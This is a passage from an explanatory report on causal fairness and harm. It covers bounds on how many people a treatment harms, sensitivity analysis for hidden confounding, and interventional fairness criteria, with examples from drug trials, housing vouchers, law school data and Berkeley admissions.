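$$\max\{0,\ \mu_0-\mu_1\}\ \le\ h\ \le\ \min\{\mu_0,\ 1-\mu_1\}.$$

The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds limit the share of people an action harms. If the success rate is lower under the action than under the default, the share harmed is at least the difference. An action can harm only people who would succeed under the default and fail under the action, so the share harmed is at most the default's success rate or the action's failure rate, whichever is smaller.

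Kallus shows how to narrow the range with features that were on record before the treatment. Suppose the patients in the drug trial are half young and half old, and that recovery rates differ by age:

| Patients | Recover on the default | Recover on the drug | Possible $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Old | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| All, ignoring age | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 to 0.3 |
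| All, using age | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.05 to 0.25 |

The last row averages the first two. Without the ages, the young patients' gains hide the drug's harm to at least a tenth of the old ones. Kallus proves that averaging the ranges this way gives the tightest bounds that the recorded features allow. In principle, more features can only help, but each one leaves fewer patients per group from which to estimate the rates.

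Using age also changes the decision. Without age, an agent could be sure the drug was the better choice only if its aversion to harm, $\lambda$, was below 1/3. For young patients it can be sure whenever $\lambda$ is below 1, and it should never give the drug to old patients, whom the drug harms on average. If only the young take the drug, 75% of all patients recover, and the drug harms at most 15% of all patients.

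Kallus shows that if we give each recorded group the treatment that works better for it on average, it is always possible that this policy harms nobody compared with giving each group the other treatment. The data can prove that it harms nobody only in degenerate cases.

When outcomes are numbers on a scale, the corresponding limits are Makarov bounds. Let $F_0(t)$ be the share of people who would score at most $t$ under the default, and $F_1(t)$ the share who would do so under the action. If 20% would score at most 50 under the default and 30% under the action, at least 10% of people must have dropped below the line. This works for any threshold, so the best lower bound comes from the threshold where $F_1(t)-F_0(t)$ is largest. In the same way, the largest value of $F_0(t)-F_1(t)$ is the smallest possible share of people who gain, and everybody else could have lost. Hence

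$$\max\Bigl\{0,\ \sup_t\,[F_1(t)-F_0(t)]\Bigr\}\ \le\ P(Y(1)<Y(0))\ \le\ 1-\max\Bigl\{0,\ \sup_t\,[F_0(t)-F_1(t)]\Bigr\},$$

where sup means the largest value over all thresholds.

Three models that fit the data from the aripiprazole trial in the last section give different estimates of the share of patients who do worse on the drug: almost none, 37% and 41%. If both sets of outcomes are normally distributed, the Makarov bounds on this share run from almost none to about 82%. The share would be as high as 82% only if the drug made most patients slightly worse and fewer than a fifth enormously better. That is implausible, but the trial's averages and spreads don't rule it out.

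### Bounds for the housing vouchers

Yan and colleagues calculate Makarov bounds within groups of people with the same recorded features, then average the bounds across groups. They applied the method to adults in the housing-voucher programme, where earlier studies had found that moving improved mental health on average. The outcome is a measure of psychological distress, and the mediator is neighbourhood poverty. One of their two estimators inserts fitted distributions directly into the formulas, and the other also corrects for errors in the fit.

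| Share of adults worse off | Simple estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.12 to 0.62 | 0.32 to 0.46 |
| Through neighbourhood poverty | 0.04 to 1.00 | 0.04 to 0.94 |
| In total | 0.13 to 0.64 | 0.34 to 0.48 |

After allowing for sampling error, Yan and colleagues conclude that the vouchers made at least 27% of participants worse off by some route other than neighbourhood poverty. They concede that their range for harm through neighbourhood poverty is too wide to establish such harm or rule it out.

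There are reasons to doubt the 27%, which would be alarming if correct. It depends on sequential ignorability, which includes a cross-world assumption. The total doesn't depend on this because vouchers were assigned at random. Both estimators also target the same bounds, so the large gap between their results comes from estimation rather than from better use of the recorded features.

The corrected interval for the total is also suspiciously narrow. A Makarov interval cannot be narrower than the overlap between the two outcome distributions, because the data would look the same whether people in the overlap were slightly better off or slightly worse off. In the aripiprazole trial, the overlap is about 82%. An interval of 0.34 to 0.48 implies that, among adults with the same recorded features, distress scores with and without a voucher overlap by less than 15% on average. It is hard to believe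 that a housing offer changes distress so much that one could usually tell from a woman's features and score whether she had been offered a voucher. Fitted distributions that follow noise in the sample could produce such an interval, though in Yan and colleagues' simulations the corrected method gave intervals that were slightly too wide.

### Choosing a point in the interval

A wide interval can still settle a question if it lies entirely on one side of the decision threshold. Suppose a patient took the drug and did not recover, and a civil court asks whether she would more likely than not have recovered on the default. Without her age, we could say only that the probability was between 0 and 1. Among old patients, 20% don't recover on the drug, and between 10% and 20% would recover only on the default. If she is old, the probability that the drug prevented her recovery is therefore between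 0.5 and 1, which meets the court's standard except at exactly 0.5. If she is young, the probability is between 0 and 0.75, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

When the line falls inside the interval, the midpoint is not a reliable estimate of the true value, as Yan and colleagues' simulation shows. The true direct fraction was 0.41, near the top of its exact bounds of 0.22 to 0.45. The true indirect fraction was 0.22, near the bottom of its bounds of 0.18 to 0.80. The true total fraction was also 0.22, about halfway between its bounds of 0.08 and 0.33.

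Another option is to plan for the worst case. Richens and colleagues advise using the largest possible harm, and Yan and colleagues suggest choosing the policy with the best average effect among those whose upper bound on indirect harm is acceptable. Designers of some decision-support systems similarly try to cap the harm from limiting a human expert's options. At each step, Huang and colleagues' program for recommending items to users considers only recommendations whose estimated unfairness, plus a margin for sampling error, is below a tolerance. In 5,000 rounds on data about email advertising, it never exceeded a tolerance of 0.1, while three programs without this rule did so more than 3,000 times each. But the margin for sampling error shrinks as the program collects data, and an interval that comes from missing counterfactuals does not.

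Worst-case rules also favour whichever option is the default. In the original trial, without ages, the drug may harm up to 30% of patients compared with the default. Withholding it prevents recovery in patients who would recover only on the drug, who make up $0.1+h$ of the population, between 10% and 40%. A regulator will reject the drug if it worries only about the patients harmed by taking it, and approve it if it worries only about those who need it to recover.

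The regulator also cannot weigh 30% of patients harmed against 10% helped, because no single model contains both figures. If the drug harms 30% of patients, withholding it denies a benefit to 40%. The regulator has to choose how much weight to give those who lose, and defend that choice on other grounds.

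## Added assumptions and sensitivity analysis

A regulator who cannot act on a range of 0 to 0.3 can narrow it by assuming more about people than the data show. Two common assumptions, additive noise and monotonicity, narrow it to a single number. Because data can't confirm either assumption, researchers have found ways to relax an assumption gradually and see when the conclusion changes.

### Additive noise

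An additive-noise model computes a variable from its causes and then adds the person's background factor, so $X = f(A) + U$. The invented hiring firm has this form because every member of group 1 loses 10 points. To find someone's score in the other group, we subtract $f$ for her actual group, which leaves a residual, and add $f$ for the other group. The residual is her background factor $U$, which we hold fixed in the counterfactual.

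This is a strong assumption, because it requires group membership to lower the best-prepared applicant's score by exactly as much as the worst-prepared applicant's. If it holds, the two groups' scores must have the same distribution apart from a shift, so data can refute it. But finding such a match does little to confirm it, since in the two salary models men's performance had the same distribution whether or not the background factor changed sign.

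The additive noise assumption can also hold for one list of variables and fail for a shorter one. Suppose that being in group 1 reduces everyone's coaching by five hours, and that each extra hour adds fewer points to the score than the one before. Additive noise can then hold for the hours, and for the score given the hours. If the analyst never recorded the hours, the assumption fails, because losing five hours lowers the score more for someone who had few hours to begin with.

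In a drug trial, additive noise means that every patient gains the average amount, so a drug that helps on average harms nobody. The assumption doesn't make sense for yes-or-no outcomes. In the qualification example, a member of group 0 who holds the qualification has a residual of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Adding it to group 1's average of 0.7 gives a counterfactual value of 1.1, but the value must be 0 or 1.

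### Monotonicity

For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts more often assume monotonicity, meaning that a change of setting never moves anyone's outcome in the wrong direction. If moving from group 0 to group 1 never makes anyone lose the qualification, then $h = 0$ and the group changes the prediction for exactly 10% of people. If the two averages were equal, monotonicity would make the predictor counterfactually fair, so comparing averages would be a sufficient test. But interviewers who mark assertive women down and assertive men up violate monotonicity, and comparing averages doesn't detect the violation.

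Monotonicity is hard to defend as a starting assumption about harm. It means that the drug never prevents a recovery, and so harms nobody, but the regulator wanted to find out whether the drug harms anyone. Data can refute the assumption, as the drug trial does by showing that the recovery rate fell among old patients. A rise in every recorded group would not confirm it, because the drug may harm some young patients even though their recovery rate doubled.

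### Training under several models at once

In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) address uncertainty about which causal model is correct by training a single predictor to be approximately counterfactually fair under several rival models. This criterion allows a person's prediction to differ slightly from what it would have been had they belonged to another group. Their training objective adds a penalty to the prediction error when the predictor violates the criterion under these models.

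The two salary models show how restrictive this can be. Suppose the performance factor $U_W$ has a standard deviation of 1, and the prediction is $\beta(A+W)$, where $\beta$ is the weight on performance. This prediction is counterfactually fair under the original equation. Under the altered one, changing a person's gender flips its sign, which changes the prediction by about $1.6\beta$ on average. If the average change must be at most 0.1 under both models, $\beta$ can't exceed about 0.06, so performance can have almost no effect on the prediction.

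The method also protects only against the models on the list. If designers list only the original model and one in which the factors a person would have as a woman and as a man have a correlation of 0.5, they can raise $\beta$ to about 0.125 and stay within the limit of 0.1. But if the true model is the altered one, which is not on their list, the average difference is 0.2. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that the method needs a finite list of known candidate models and asked where it would come from. I think this is the right objection, though a list of two or three models is still better than a list of one.

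### How much hidden confounding a fair predictor can stand

In sensitivity analysis, an analyst varies one feature of a model continuously instead of listing models. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. The analyst assumes a strength for a hidden cause, recomputes the result, and repeats this with stronger causes until the conclusion fails. Experts then judge whether a cause that strong is believable. Nobody has to assign probabilities to the strengths, so the result, unlike the COMPAS intervals, doesn't depend on a prior.

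Kilbertus and colleagues apply the idea to the law school data. In their model, race $A$ affects an applicant's college grades $G$, and both affect the admission test score $L$:

$$G = f_G(A) + \varepsilon_G, \qquad L = f_L(A, G) + \varepsilon_L.$$

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit the guessed model, Model A, in which the errors $\varepsilon_G$ and $\varepsilon_L$ are independent.
2. Compute each applicant's residuals and train a predictor of first-year grades on the residuals alone. It is counterfactually fair if Model A is right.
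3. Choose a correlation $p$ between the errors, which stands for a hidden common cause of grades and test scores. Refit the equations with this correlation to get Model B, and treat Model B as the truth.
4. Use Model B to compute the grades and test score that each applicant would have had if her race had been different.
5. Give these counterfactual scores to the predictor, which still computes residuals with Model A's equations, and average the squared change in its predictions.

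The analyst repeats the last three steps for larger correlations, up to a limit that Kilbertus and colleagues call the confounding budget.

With more than two features, it may be impossible to set every correlation to the limit. If one error has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two can't be uncorrelated with each other. A program therefore searches for the combination that produces the most unfairness. Because it improves its answer step by step from a starting point, it may stop at a local maximum and understate the worst case.

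On the law school data, unfairness rose as soon as $p$ moved away from 0, stayed roughly level between 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again beyond that. Negative correlations produced less unfairness than positive ones. The second experiment used the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service to predict health from race and three indices of satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. When all three errors were allowed to correlate, unfairness again rose, levelled off and then rose further.

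In both experiments, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one that used every variable and one that left out only race. But Kilbertus and colleagues measured the unfairness of the ordinary predictors differently, as the distance between their predictions and the fair predictor's. A predictor that gives everyone the same grade would have a positive score on that measure, even though it is perfectly fair.

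### A hidden cause that does no damage

There is a further reason to doubt the curves. Suppose that Model B is

$$G = -2A + \varepsilon_G, \qquad L = -A + G + \varepsilon_L,$$

where both errors have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Model A ignores the correlation, so it overstates the effect of grades on the test and fits $L = 1.5\,G + \varepsilon$, with no direct effect of race. Take an applicant from group 1 with $\varepsilon_G = \varepsilon_L = 1$. Her $G$ is −1 and her $L$ is −1, so Model A gives her residuals of 1 and 0.5. In group 0 she would have had $G = 1$ and $L = 2$, and Model A would again have given her residuals of 1 and 0.5. Her prediction doesn't change.

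This happens because Model A's residual for $L$ equals $\varepsilon_L - 0.5\,\varepsilon_G$, and race affects neither error. The same cancellation occurs at every correlation, in both the law school and survey models, if the equations include ordinary terms for race and the earlier scores and the fit doesn't penalize large coefficients. Kilbertus and colleagues use such a penalty, which may have produced the unfairness they measured, perhaps along with numerical error. They themselves suspect that a small misfit caused the initial rise and numerical instability caused the final one.

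So a hidden cause that the features share threatens counterfactual fairness less than the experiments suggest. But it matters for path-specific criteria, since in Model A race had no direct effect on the test, when the true effect was −1.

A hidden cause of both race and grades is much more serious. Suppose that family background accounts for half of the two-point gap in $G$, so that changing the applicant's race would raise her $G$ by only 1. Her residual for $G$ would then fall from 1 to 0, changing her prediction. The procedure doesn't vary this kind of confounding. It also keeps additive noise in Model B, so it doesn't test whether residuals carry over. Kilbertus (2021) acknowledges in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* that the method covers only one type of confounding and assumes a certain form for the equations.

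### Hidden causes of the attribute itself

Kilbertus and colleagues left out confounding between the protected attribute and the other variables. In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Maresa Schröder, Dennis Frauen and Stefan Feuerriegel vary this confounding and don't assume additive noise. They bound the direct, indirect and spurious effects, which are averages over groups, so their method doesn't address counterfactual fairness.

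A parameter $\Gamma$ limits the strength of the confounding. In the simplest version, learning the value of the hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds that a person belongs to group 1 by at most $\Gamma$. At $\Gamma = 1$ there is no confounding.

Suppose that the 60% and 70% in the qualification example come from records with equally many people in each group. At $\Gamma = 2$, between 45% and 70% of people would hold the qualification if everyone were put in group 0, and between 55% and 77.5% would if everyone were put in group 1. These ranges overlap, so the records no longer show that the group has any effect. The ranges first touch at $\Gamma = 4/3$, so a hidden factor that changes the odds of group membership by a factor of 4/3 could explain the whole gap.

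Schröder and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of threshold when nobody knows how strong the confounding is. When experts have a good idea of its strength, they can set $\Gamma$ by comparing the confounding with the effect of a recorded variable, for example by assuming that no hidden cause has a stronger effect than a person's neighbourhood.

For the nested counterfactuals in direct and indirect effects, they first rewrite each effect in terms that involve one intervention at a time. They bound each term with $\Gamma$ and combine the results. They also build the bounds into the training of a neural network, which must predict well while keeping the worst case of each effect below a chosen limit. On artificial data with a hidden cause of the attribute and the outcome, the bounds after training were:

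| How they trained the network | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy only | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| For fairness, assuming no hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| For fairness, allowing hidden causes | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

Training for fairness, even without allowing for hidden causes, produced most of the improvement in the indirect effect. Allowing for hidden causes mainly reduced the direct effect, from about 0.05 to almost 0. These are averages of five runs, and the 0.05 had a standard deviation of 0.05, so the size of this reduction is uncertain.

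They also predicted the prison sentences of American drug offenders. A standard network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while a network that allowed for hidden causes predicted similar sentences for both. The true effects are unknown, so these results cannot be checked against them.

The method doesn't cover a hidden cause of both the mediator and the outcome. The three companies with the same records differed in this way. Group membership had no hidden causes in that example, so an analyst could correctly set $\Gamma = 1$. The analyst would then get a direct effect of 0.5 for all three companies, which is right for only one of them.

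### Errors in the data behind an audit

Many audits use simpler criteria, such as equal error rates, which are sensitive to other problems. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, study three of them. The recorded outcome may be a poor proxy for the one that matters, as when a firm uses biased performance reviews to measure employee quality. The data may leave people out, as when a bank has repayment data only for applicants who got a loan. Or the firm's own policies may affect the outcome, as when a bank charges one group higher interest, making its members more likely to default.

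Fawkes and colleagues checked 14 standard datasets and found at least one of these problems in every one, and all three in about 60%. In their method, the analyst draws the problem as a causal graph, limits how large the problem can be and adds any other knowledge. A program then finds the smallest and largest values of the fairness measure that fit these assumptions. If the program stops early, its bounds are wider than necessary but still valid. The method can bound any suitable quantity that depends on the causal model, including the share of people whose prediction would change if their group were different.

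Researchers have found that realistic errors can make the bounds so wide that an audit is useless, and that demographic parity is the most robust measure. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants have good reviews and a program accepts 40 of them, or 80%. If 10 of the other applicants were also good but had biased reviewers, the true acceptance rate among good applicants could be anywhere from 40 in 60 (67%) to 50 in 60 (83%), depending on how many of those 10 the program accepted. Demographic parity doesn't use the reviews, so errors in them can't affect it. But for the same reason, it can't show whether the program accepts the right people.

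Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, ask whether patients who would die without a treatment are equally likely to get it regardless of race. Doctors may choose patients for unrecorded reasons, but records from before the treatment existed show how many similar patients died without it.

In one example, 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of the treated patients would have survived anyway, so doctors treated between 40 and 50 of the 90 who needed treatment. Suppose that in another period doctors treat only 20 of 100 equally sick patients, and so at most 20 of the 90 in need. The treatment rates among patients in need then differ by at least 20 in 90, or 22 percentage points. This bound requires no assumption about hidden causes, but it requires that the risk of death without treatment was the same in both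 periods. A new variant of a virus could change that risk.

When these bounds are too wide, Byun and colleagues add a limit on the strength of confounding. They applied the method to Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, and concluded that hidden causes as strong as important recorded ones could not explain the racial inequity in who received it.

Their definition of need uses only what would happen without treatment. They considered looking at patients who would die without the drug and survive with it, but say this would require much stronger assumptions. That approach would depend on how the two outcomes pair up in the same patient.

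### Sensitivity analysis as evidence for regulators

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that lenders and employers include such analysis in the records they keep for regulators, with the European Union's AI Act in mind. The institution would publish a causal graph before using a system and mark each path from the protected attribute as allowed or forbidden. Each decision would then come with a signed record tied to that version of the graph, so the institution couldn't change its causal account after a complaint.

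The main measure, called the Causal Harm Rate, is the share of people whose decision would change if their protected attribute changed along the forbidden paths only. Despite its name, it measures unfairness rather than harm, since it counts people who would gain as well as people who would lose. An institution complies if the rate is at most 5%.

Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the measure on 10,000 artificial loan applicants whose overall characteristics match statistics from the Palestine Monetary Authority. With direct discrimination against women, the rate was 43.0%. They added a hidden cause at four strengths and refitted the model each time. Even at the greatest strength, the lower confidence limit was about 21%. On 1,000 real records from a German credit dataset, the rate was 20.4% and the lower limit never fell below 17.2%, while the gap in approval rates was only 8.7 percentage points.

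These checks show that a finding of discrimination can survive confounding. A regulator should worry more about false findings of compliance. When Kareem and Çeliktaş removed the direct arrow from gender to the decision in the published graph, the rate fell from 43.0% to 1.2%, and the discriminating lender passed. Publishing the graph early doesn't prevent this, because the lender can publish a graph that favors it from the start. An auditor who can run the lender's program could catch the missing gender arrow by changing the recorded gender, but this test wouldn't reveal a missing arrow between two facts of an applicant's life.

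One of their results is also hard to interpret. In a test of discrimination through a proxy, the lender penalises applicants over 55, and the rate is 38.6%. But in the published equations age doesn't depend on gender, so changing an applicant's gender could not affect the lender's decision through her age.

### Sensitivity analysis for harm

Most of these tools vary the assumed amount of confounding, but a randomised trial removes confounding. Applied to the drug trial, they would show no sensitivity, even though the share of patients harmed still depends on how each patient's two potential outcomes pair up. An analyst can vary the assumed pairing instead.

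One way to run a sensitivity analysis is to give each patient two hidden, normally distributed scores, one for how well she would do on the default and one for the drug, and to vary the correlation between them. She recovers on the default if her default score is in the top 60%, and on the drug if her drug score is in the top 70%. Every correlation reproduces the trial's results. At a correlation of 1, the two scores are the same, so nobody who would recover on the default fails on the drug. At −1, the patients who do best on one treatment do worst on the other, and the share who would recover on the default but fail on the drug is as large as the trial allows.

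| Correlation between the scores | Share of all patients harmed ($h$) | Share harmed among those who would recover on the default | Chance that the drug prevented recovery, for a patient who took it and did not recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| −1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 |

If a regulator tolerates harm to 10% of patients, the drug passes if the correlation is above about 0.55. The normal scores are just a convenient way to order the possibilities, and doctors may find the third column easier to judge. The drug exceeds the tolerance if it prevents recovery in more than one in six of the patients who would have recovered on the default. A civil court would reach its more-likely-than-not threshold at a correlation of about 0.22.

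Fairness auditors could use the same scale. If the two columns of outcomes show whether a person would be qualified in group 0 and in group 1, a correlation of 0.55 means that 30% of predictions depend on the group. When the figures come from records, the auditor also has to vary the confounding, because the 60% and 70% are uncertain too.

Recorded features can make the conclusion much less sensitive to the assumed correlation. Suppose that doctors give the drug only to young patients, of whom 30% recover on the default and 60% on the drug. If the two scores are unrelated among the young, the drug harms 6% of all patients. It harms more than 10% only if the correlation is below about −0.55, which would mean that the drug prevents recovery in more than two thirds of the young patients who would have recovered on the default. Most doctors would find two thirds much harder to believe than one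 in six.

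## Criteria that need only interventional quantities

Regulators can avoid arguing about how patients' hidden scores correlate by choosing a criterion that doesn't depend on the correlation. Several definitions of fairness, and one definition of harm, compare only what happens to a population, or to a subgroup defined by recorded traits, when somebody sets a variable. An analyst can estimate these effects from an ideal experiment, or from ordinary records if she knows the causal graph and has measured the relevant common causes. But these criteria don't compare the same person's outcomes under different settings of the variable, so they can miss losses that other people's gains cancel out.

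### Proxies and resolving variables

Kilbertus and colleagues, whose 2017 paper proved the limits of observational criteria, sidestep the question of what it would mean to change somebody's race. They look instead at proxies, which are observable things that the attribute influences and that shouldn't affect a decision, such as a person's name. A predictor shows no proxy discrimination if its predictions have the same distribution whatever value we give the proxy $N$:

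$$P(\hat Y \mid do(N = n)) = P(\hat Y \mid do(N = n')).$$

Let $N$ be 1 for applicants with a name typical of group 1, and suppose that past employers discriminated against people with such names, so that an applicant's work experience is $X = -2A - 3N + U$. Her experience already reflects her name, so leaving the name out of the inputs doesn't remove its influence. Adding $3N$ to $X$ cancels that influence and gives the predictor $X + 3N = -2A + U$.

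The 3 has to be the effect of the name itself. If the groups are equally large, and 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have such names, people with these names average 4.2 points less experience than everyone else, partly because they are more likely to belong to group 1. A designer who used the 4.2 from the records would overcompensate, which Kilbertus and colleagues warn against. Comparing people within the same group gives the right figure.

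The corrected predictor still penalises group 1 by two points. The criterion allows this because it rules out only influence that passes through the proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the benevolent viewpoint. On the sceptical viewpoint, every path from the attribute to the prediction is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, which is one that the attribute influences in a way we accept, such as the choice of department at Berkeley. A predictor with a suspect path shows unresolved discrimination.

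Unresolved discrimination is a property of the graph, so an auditor who has only records needs a further assumption, called faithfulness, to detect it. Under faithfulness, influences never cancel exactly, so every arrow produces a statistical dependence in the data. This assumption is least safe for the systems auditors most want to check because, as Kilbertus and colleagues point out, designers of fair predictors create exact cancellations on purpose, as in $X + 3N$.

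### Fixing other variables as well

A college has two departments. One admits only qualified men and the other only qualified women. Half of each sex is qualified, and applicants choose a department at random. Men and women then have the same chance of admission, a quarter, and setting everybody's sex would change nothing on average. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, use this example to argue that a criterion should also hold when we fix other variables. They require

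$$P(\hat Y = y \mid do(A=0), do(K=k)) = P(\hat Y = y \mid do(A=1), do(K=k))$$

for every set $K$ of recorded variables other than the attribute and the decision, including the empty set. They call this interventional fairness. The college fails when $K$ is the department, since the first department admits half of the men we send there and none of the women.

Interventional fairness does not treat any influence of the attribute on the decision as acceptable, so Salimi and colleagues also define justifiable fairness, which lets the user mark some variables as admissible and requires the equation only for sets $K$ that contain all of them. Justifiable fairness holds whenever every path from the attribute to the decision passes through an admissible variable. Kilbertus and colleagues impose the same condition for resolving variables, but justifiable fairness adds a formula that an experiment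 could check.

Fixing the department can give different admission rates from those recorded within departments. In another of their examples, both departments admit every qualified applicant and nobody else, and half of each sex is again qualified. Only a tenth of the men apply to department 1, all of them qualified. Half of the women apply to each department, but most of the qualified women choose department 1. The records then show department 1 admitting 100% of men and 80% of women, and department 2 admitting 44% of men and 20% of women, so both departments appear to favour men. If we assigned applicants to departments ourselves, each department would admit half of the men and half of the women. An analyst can calculate these rates from the records if they include qualifications.

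A rule can be counterfactually fair and still violate one of these criteria, so calling them weaker than counterfactual fairness is a little misleading. The invented hiring firm's rule "hire if $X + 10A \ge 60$" is counterfactually fair, but it violates interventional fairness, because among applicants whose score we set to 55 it hires members of group 1 and rejects members of group 0. Counterfactual fairness sometimes requires a firm to use the attribute to undo the attribute's own effects, and Salimi and colleagues forbid this. If the test score counts as admissible, the rule "hire if $X \ge 60$" is justifiably fair, although it hires two thirds of one group and one third of the other.

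Salimi and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that requires no causal graph. If, in the training data, the outcome is independent of the inadmissible variables among people with the same values of the admissible variables, then any classifier that reproduces the outcome's rates is justifiably fair. When the data don't meet this condition, their program adds and deletes as few records as possible to satisfy it. On the Adult census data, one version of the program removed almost half of the measured discrimination and reduced accuracy by 1%.

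The smallest repair isn't always a sensible one. If a department admitted three of five applicants who play football and both applicants who play chess, no single change would make admission independent of the hobby, and one of the repairs that needs only two changes is to delete both chess players. Such results should be less drastic in larger datasets, but minimising the number of changes does not rule them out.

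*Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) deals with graphs in which data and background knowledge have settled the direction of only some arrows. A prediction is guaranteed to be interventionally fair if it uses only admissible variables and variables the attribute doesn't affect, so a designer needs to know only which variables are downstream of the attribute. Because this restriction can exclude useful information, the paper proposes using downstream variables too and trading off the predictor's error against its remaining unfairness.

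### When the rates are equal

Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion can miss discrimination. In their example, a college admits men who get heads and women who get tails on a coin flip, but it records only each applicant's sex and the admission decision. It admits half of each sex, so it is interventionally fair. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other sex. If the college recorded the coin flips, holding the result fixed would reveal the discrimination.

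They argue that interventional fairness is the strongest criterion that data can test and that still detects discrimination between groups. They add that, under faithfulness, it also guarantees fairness to individuals. This is correct, but faithfulness rules out the coin example by assumption, and a firm that adjusts its decisions until the rates match would deliberately create that kind of cancellation.

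Average effects within smaller groups detect some of what the overall average hides. Let $Z$ be a recorded feature that the attribute doesn't affect, such as home region, and suppose that it accounts for everything the attribute has in common with other variables. The covariate-specific and attribute-specific effects are then

$$\begin{aligned} E[\hat Y_1 - \hat Y_0 \mid Z=z] &= E[\hat Y \mid A=1, z] - E[\hat Y \mid A=0, z], \\ E[\hat Y_1 - \hat Y_0 \mid A=a] &= \sum_z E[\hat Y_1 - \hat Y_0 \mid Z=z]\,P(z \mid A=a). \end{aligned}$$

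Plečko and Bareinboim list the averages over people with the same birthplace and over people of one race as identifiable. The attribute-specific effect is strictly a counterfactual quantity, because it describes how members of one group would have fared in the other, but here it can be estimated from records.

Suppose a firm hires 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 in the north, and the reverse in the south. Half of all applicants live in each region, the groups are equally large, and 80% of group 1 lives in the north. The firm then hires 56% of each group, and the average effect of belonging to group 1 is zero, because it raises the hiring rate by 20 percentage points in the north and lowers it by 20 in the south. Belonging to group 1 raises the hiring rate of people in group 1 by 12 points and would lower the rate of people in group 0 by 12. These figures don't determine how many northerners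 would lose a job by joining group 1, because that again depends on how each person's outcomes under the two groups pair up.

In return, designers keep more accuracy. Under both salary models from earlier in this report, the prediction $A + W$ has the same distribution whether we set everyone to be a man or a woman. A designer who must equalise only those distributions can therefore give performance its full weight, compared with about 0.06 for a designer who must protect individuals under both models.

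### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when nothing influences both the attribute and the other variables. If each person's prediction would be the same in either group, the predictions would have the same distribution whichever group everyone was placed in. Without a shared cause, each group's recorded predictions have that distribution too. Rosenblatt and Witter's 2023 claim that the two criteria are equivalent is therefore half right. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, prove the implication for the Berkeley admissions, even if a hidden cause influences both department choice and admission. Under their assumption that nothing confounds sex, Berkeley's overall gap of almost ten points rules out counterfactual fairness in its original form. The implication fails when the attribute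 shares a cause with other variables, as it did for the lender who used location.

Silva's 2024 reply argues that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. His standardised score satisfies parity, but it is counterfactually fair only if people would keep the same rank within their group after changing group. A firm could also equalise hiring rates by hiring the best third of group 0 and the worst third of group 1, which would mean rejecting the strongest applicants from group 1.

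The equivalence claim is still partly right. Whenever a predictor satisfies parity and the graph places no other restriction on the features, at least one causal model that fits the data makes the predictor counterfactually fair, namely the model in which everybody would keep the same position in the ranking of predictions if their attribute changed. An auditor who observes parity can't refute that model by experimenting on the attribute alone. In that sense, parity is the part of counterfactual fairness that an auditor can check with data, though Silva is right that it isn't the whole.

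### Berkeley as a statistical test

Bhadane and colleagues treat each definition of fairness as a hypothesis about the causal model and ask what it rules out in the data. They first assume that department choice and admission have no hidden common cause. The graph then has no arrow from sex to admission exactly when, with the department fixed, no individual's decision would change with sex, so these two definitions are the same hypothesis. A weaker hypothesis is that sex has zero average effect on admission when the department is fixed. Both hypotheses imply that admission is independent of sex among applicants to the same department, so one test serves for both. If the data fail this test, the admissions were unfair. If they pass, fairness remains undecided, because decisions in every department could depend on a coin like Salimi and colleagues'.

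The statistician William Kruskal objected in the 1970s that something unrecorded, such as an applicant's home state, might influence both the choice of department and the decision. Comparing rates within departments would then mislead, as it did in the college that admitted only qualified applicants. To allow for this, Bhadane and colleagues use an inequality that Pearl derived in 1995. If sex affects admission only through the department, then for every department $d$

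$$\max_s P(d, \text{admitted} \mid s) + \max_s P(d, \text{rejected} \mid s) \le 1.$$

To see why, suppose that 60% of all men apply to department $d$ and are admitted, while 60% of all women apply there and are rejected. If sex had no direct effect on admission, the department would admit at least 60% of people if they applied and reject at least 60%. These shares cannot add up to more than 100%, so the department must be treating men and women differently.

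Bhadane and colleagues used the counts for Berkeley's six largest departments to sample a million distributions from the posterior under a flat prior. None violated the inequality. They conclude that the available data cannot determine whether the admissions were fair.

The test would have given the same result whatever admissions decisions Berkeley had made. No department attracted as many as a third of the male or a third of the female applicants, so the left-hand side could not have exceeded two thirds, even if Berkeley had admitted every man and rejected every woman. A hidden cause could in principle produce that extreme pattern without any discrimination, by sending men only to departments that would accept them and women only to departments that would not. Few people would believe in such a cause, so a sensitivity analysis that limits the strength of hidden causes would be more informative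 than a test that allows all of them.

### Harm without counterfactuals

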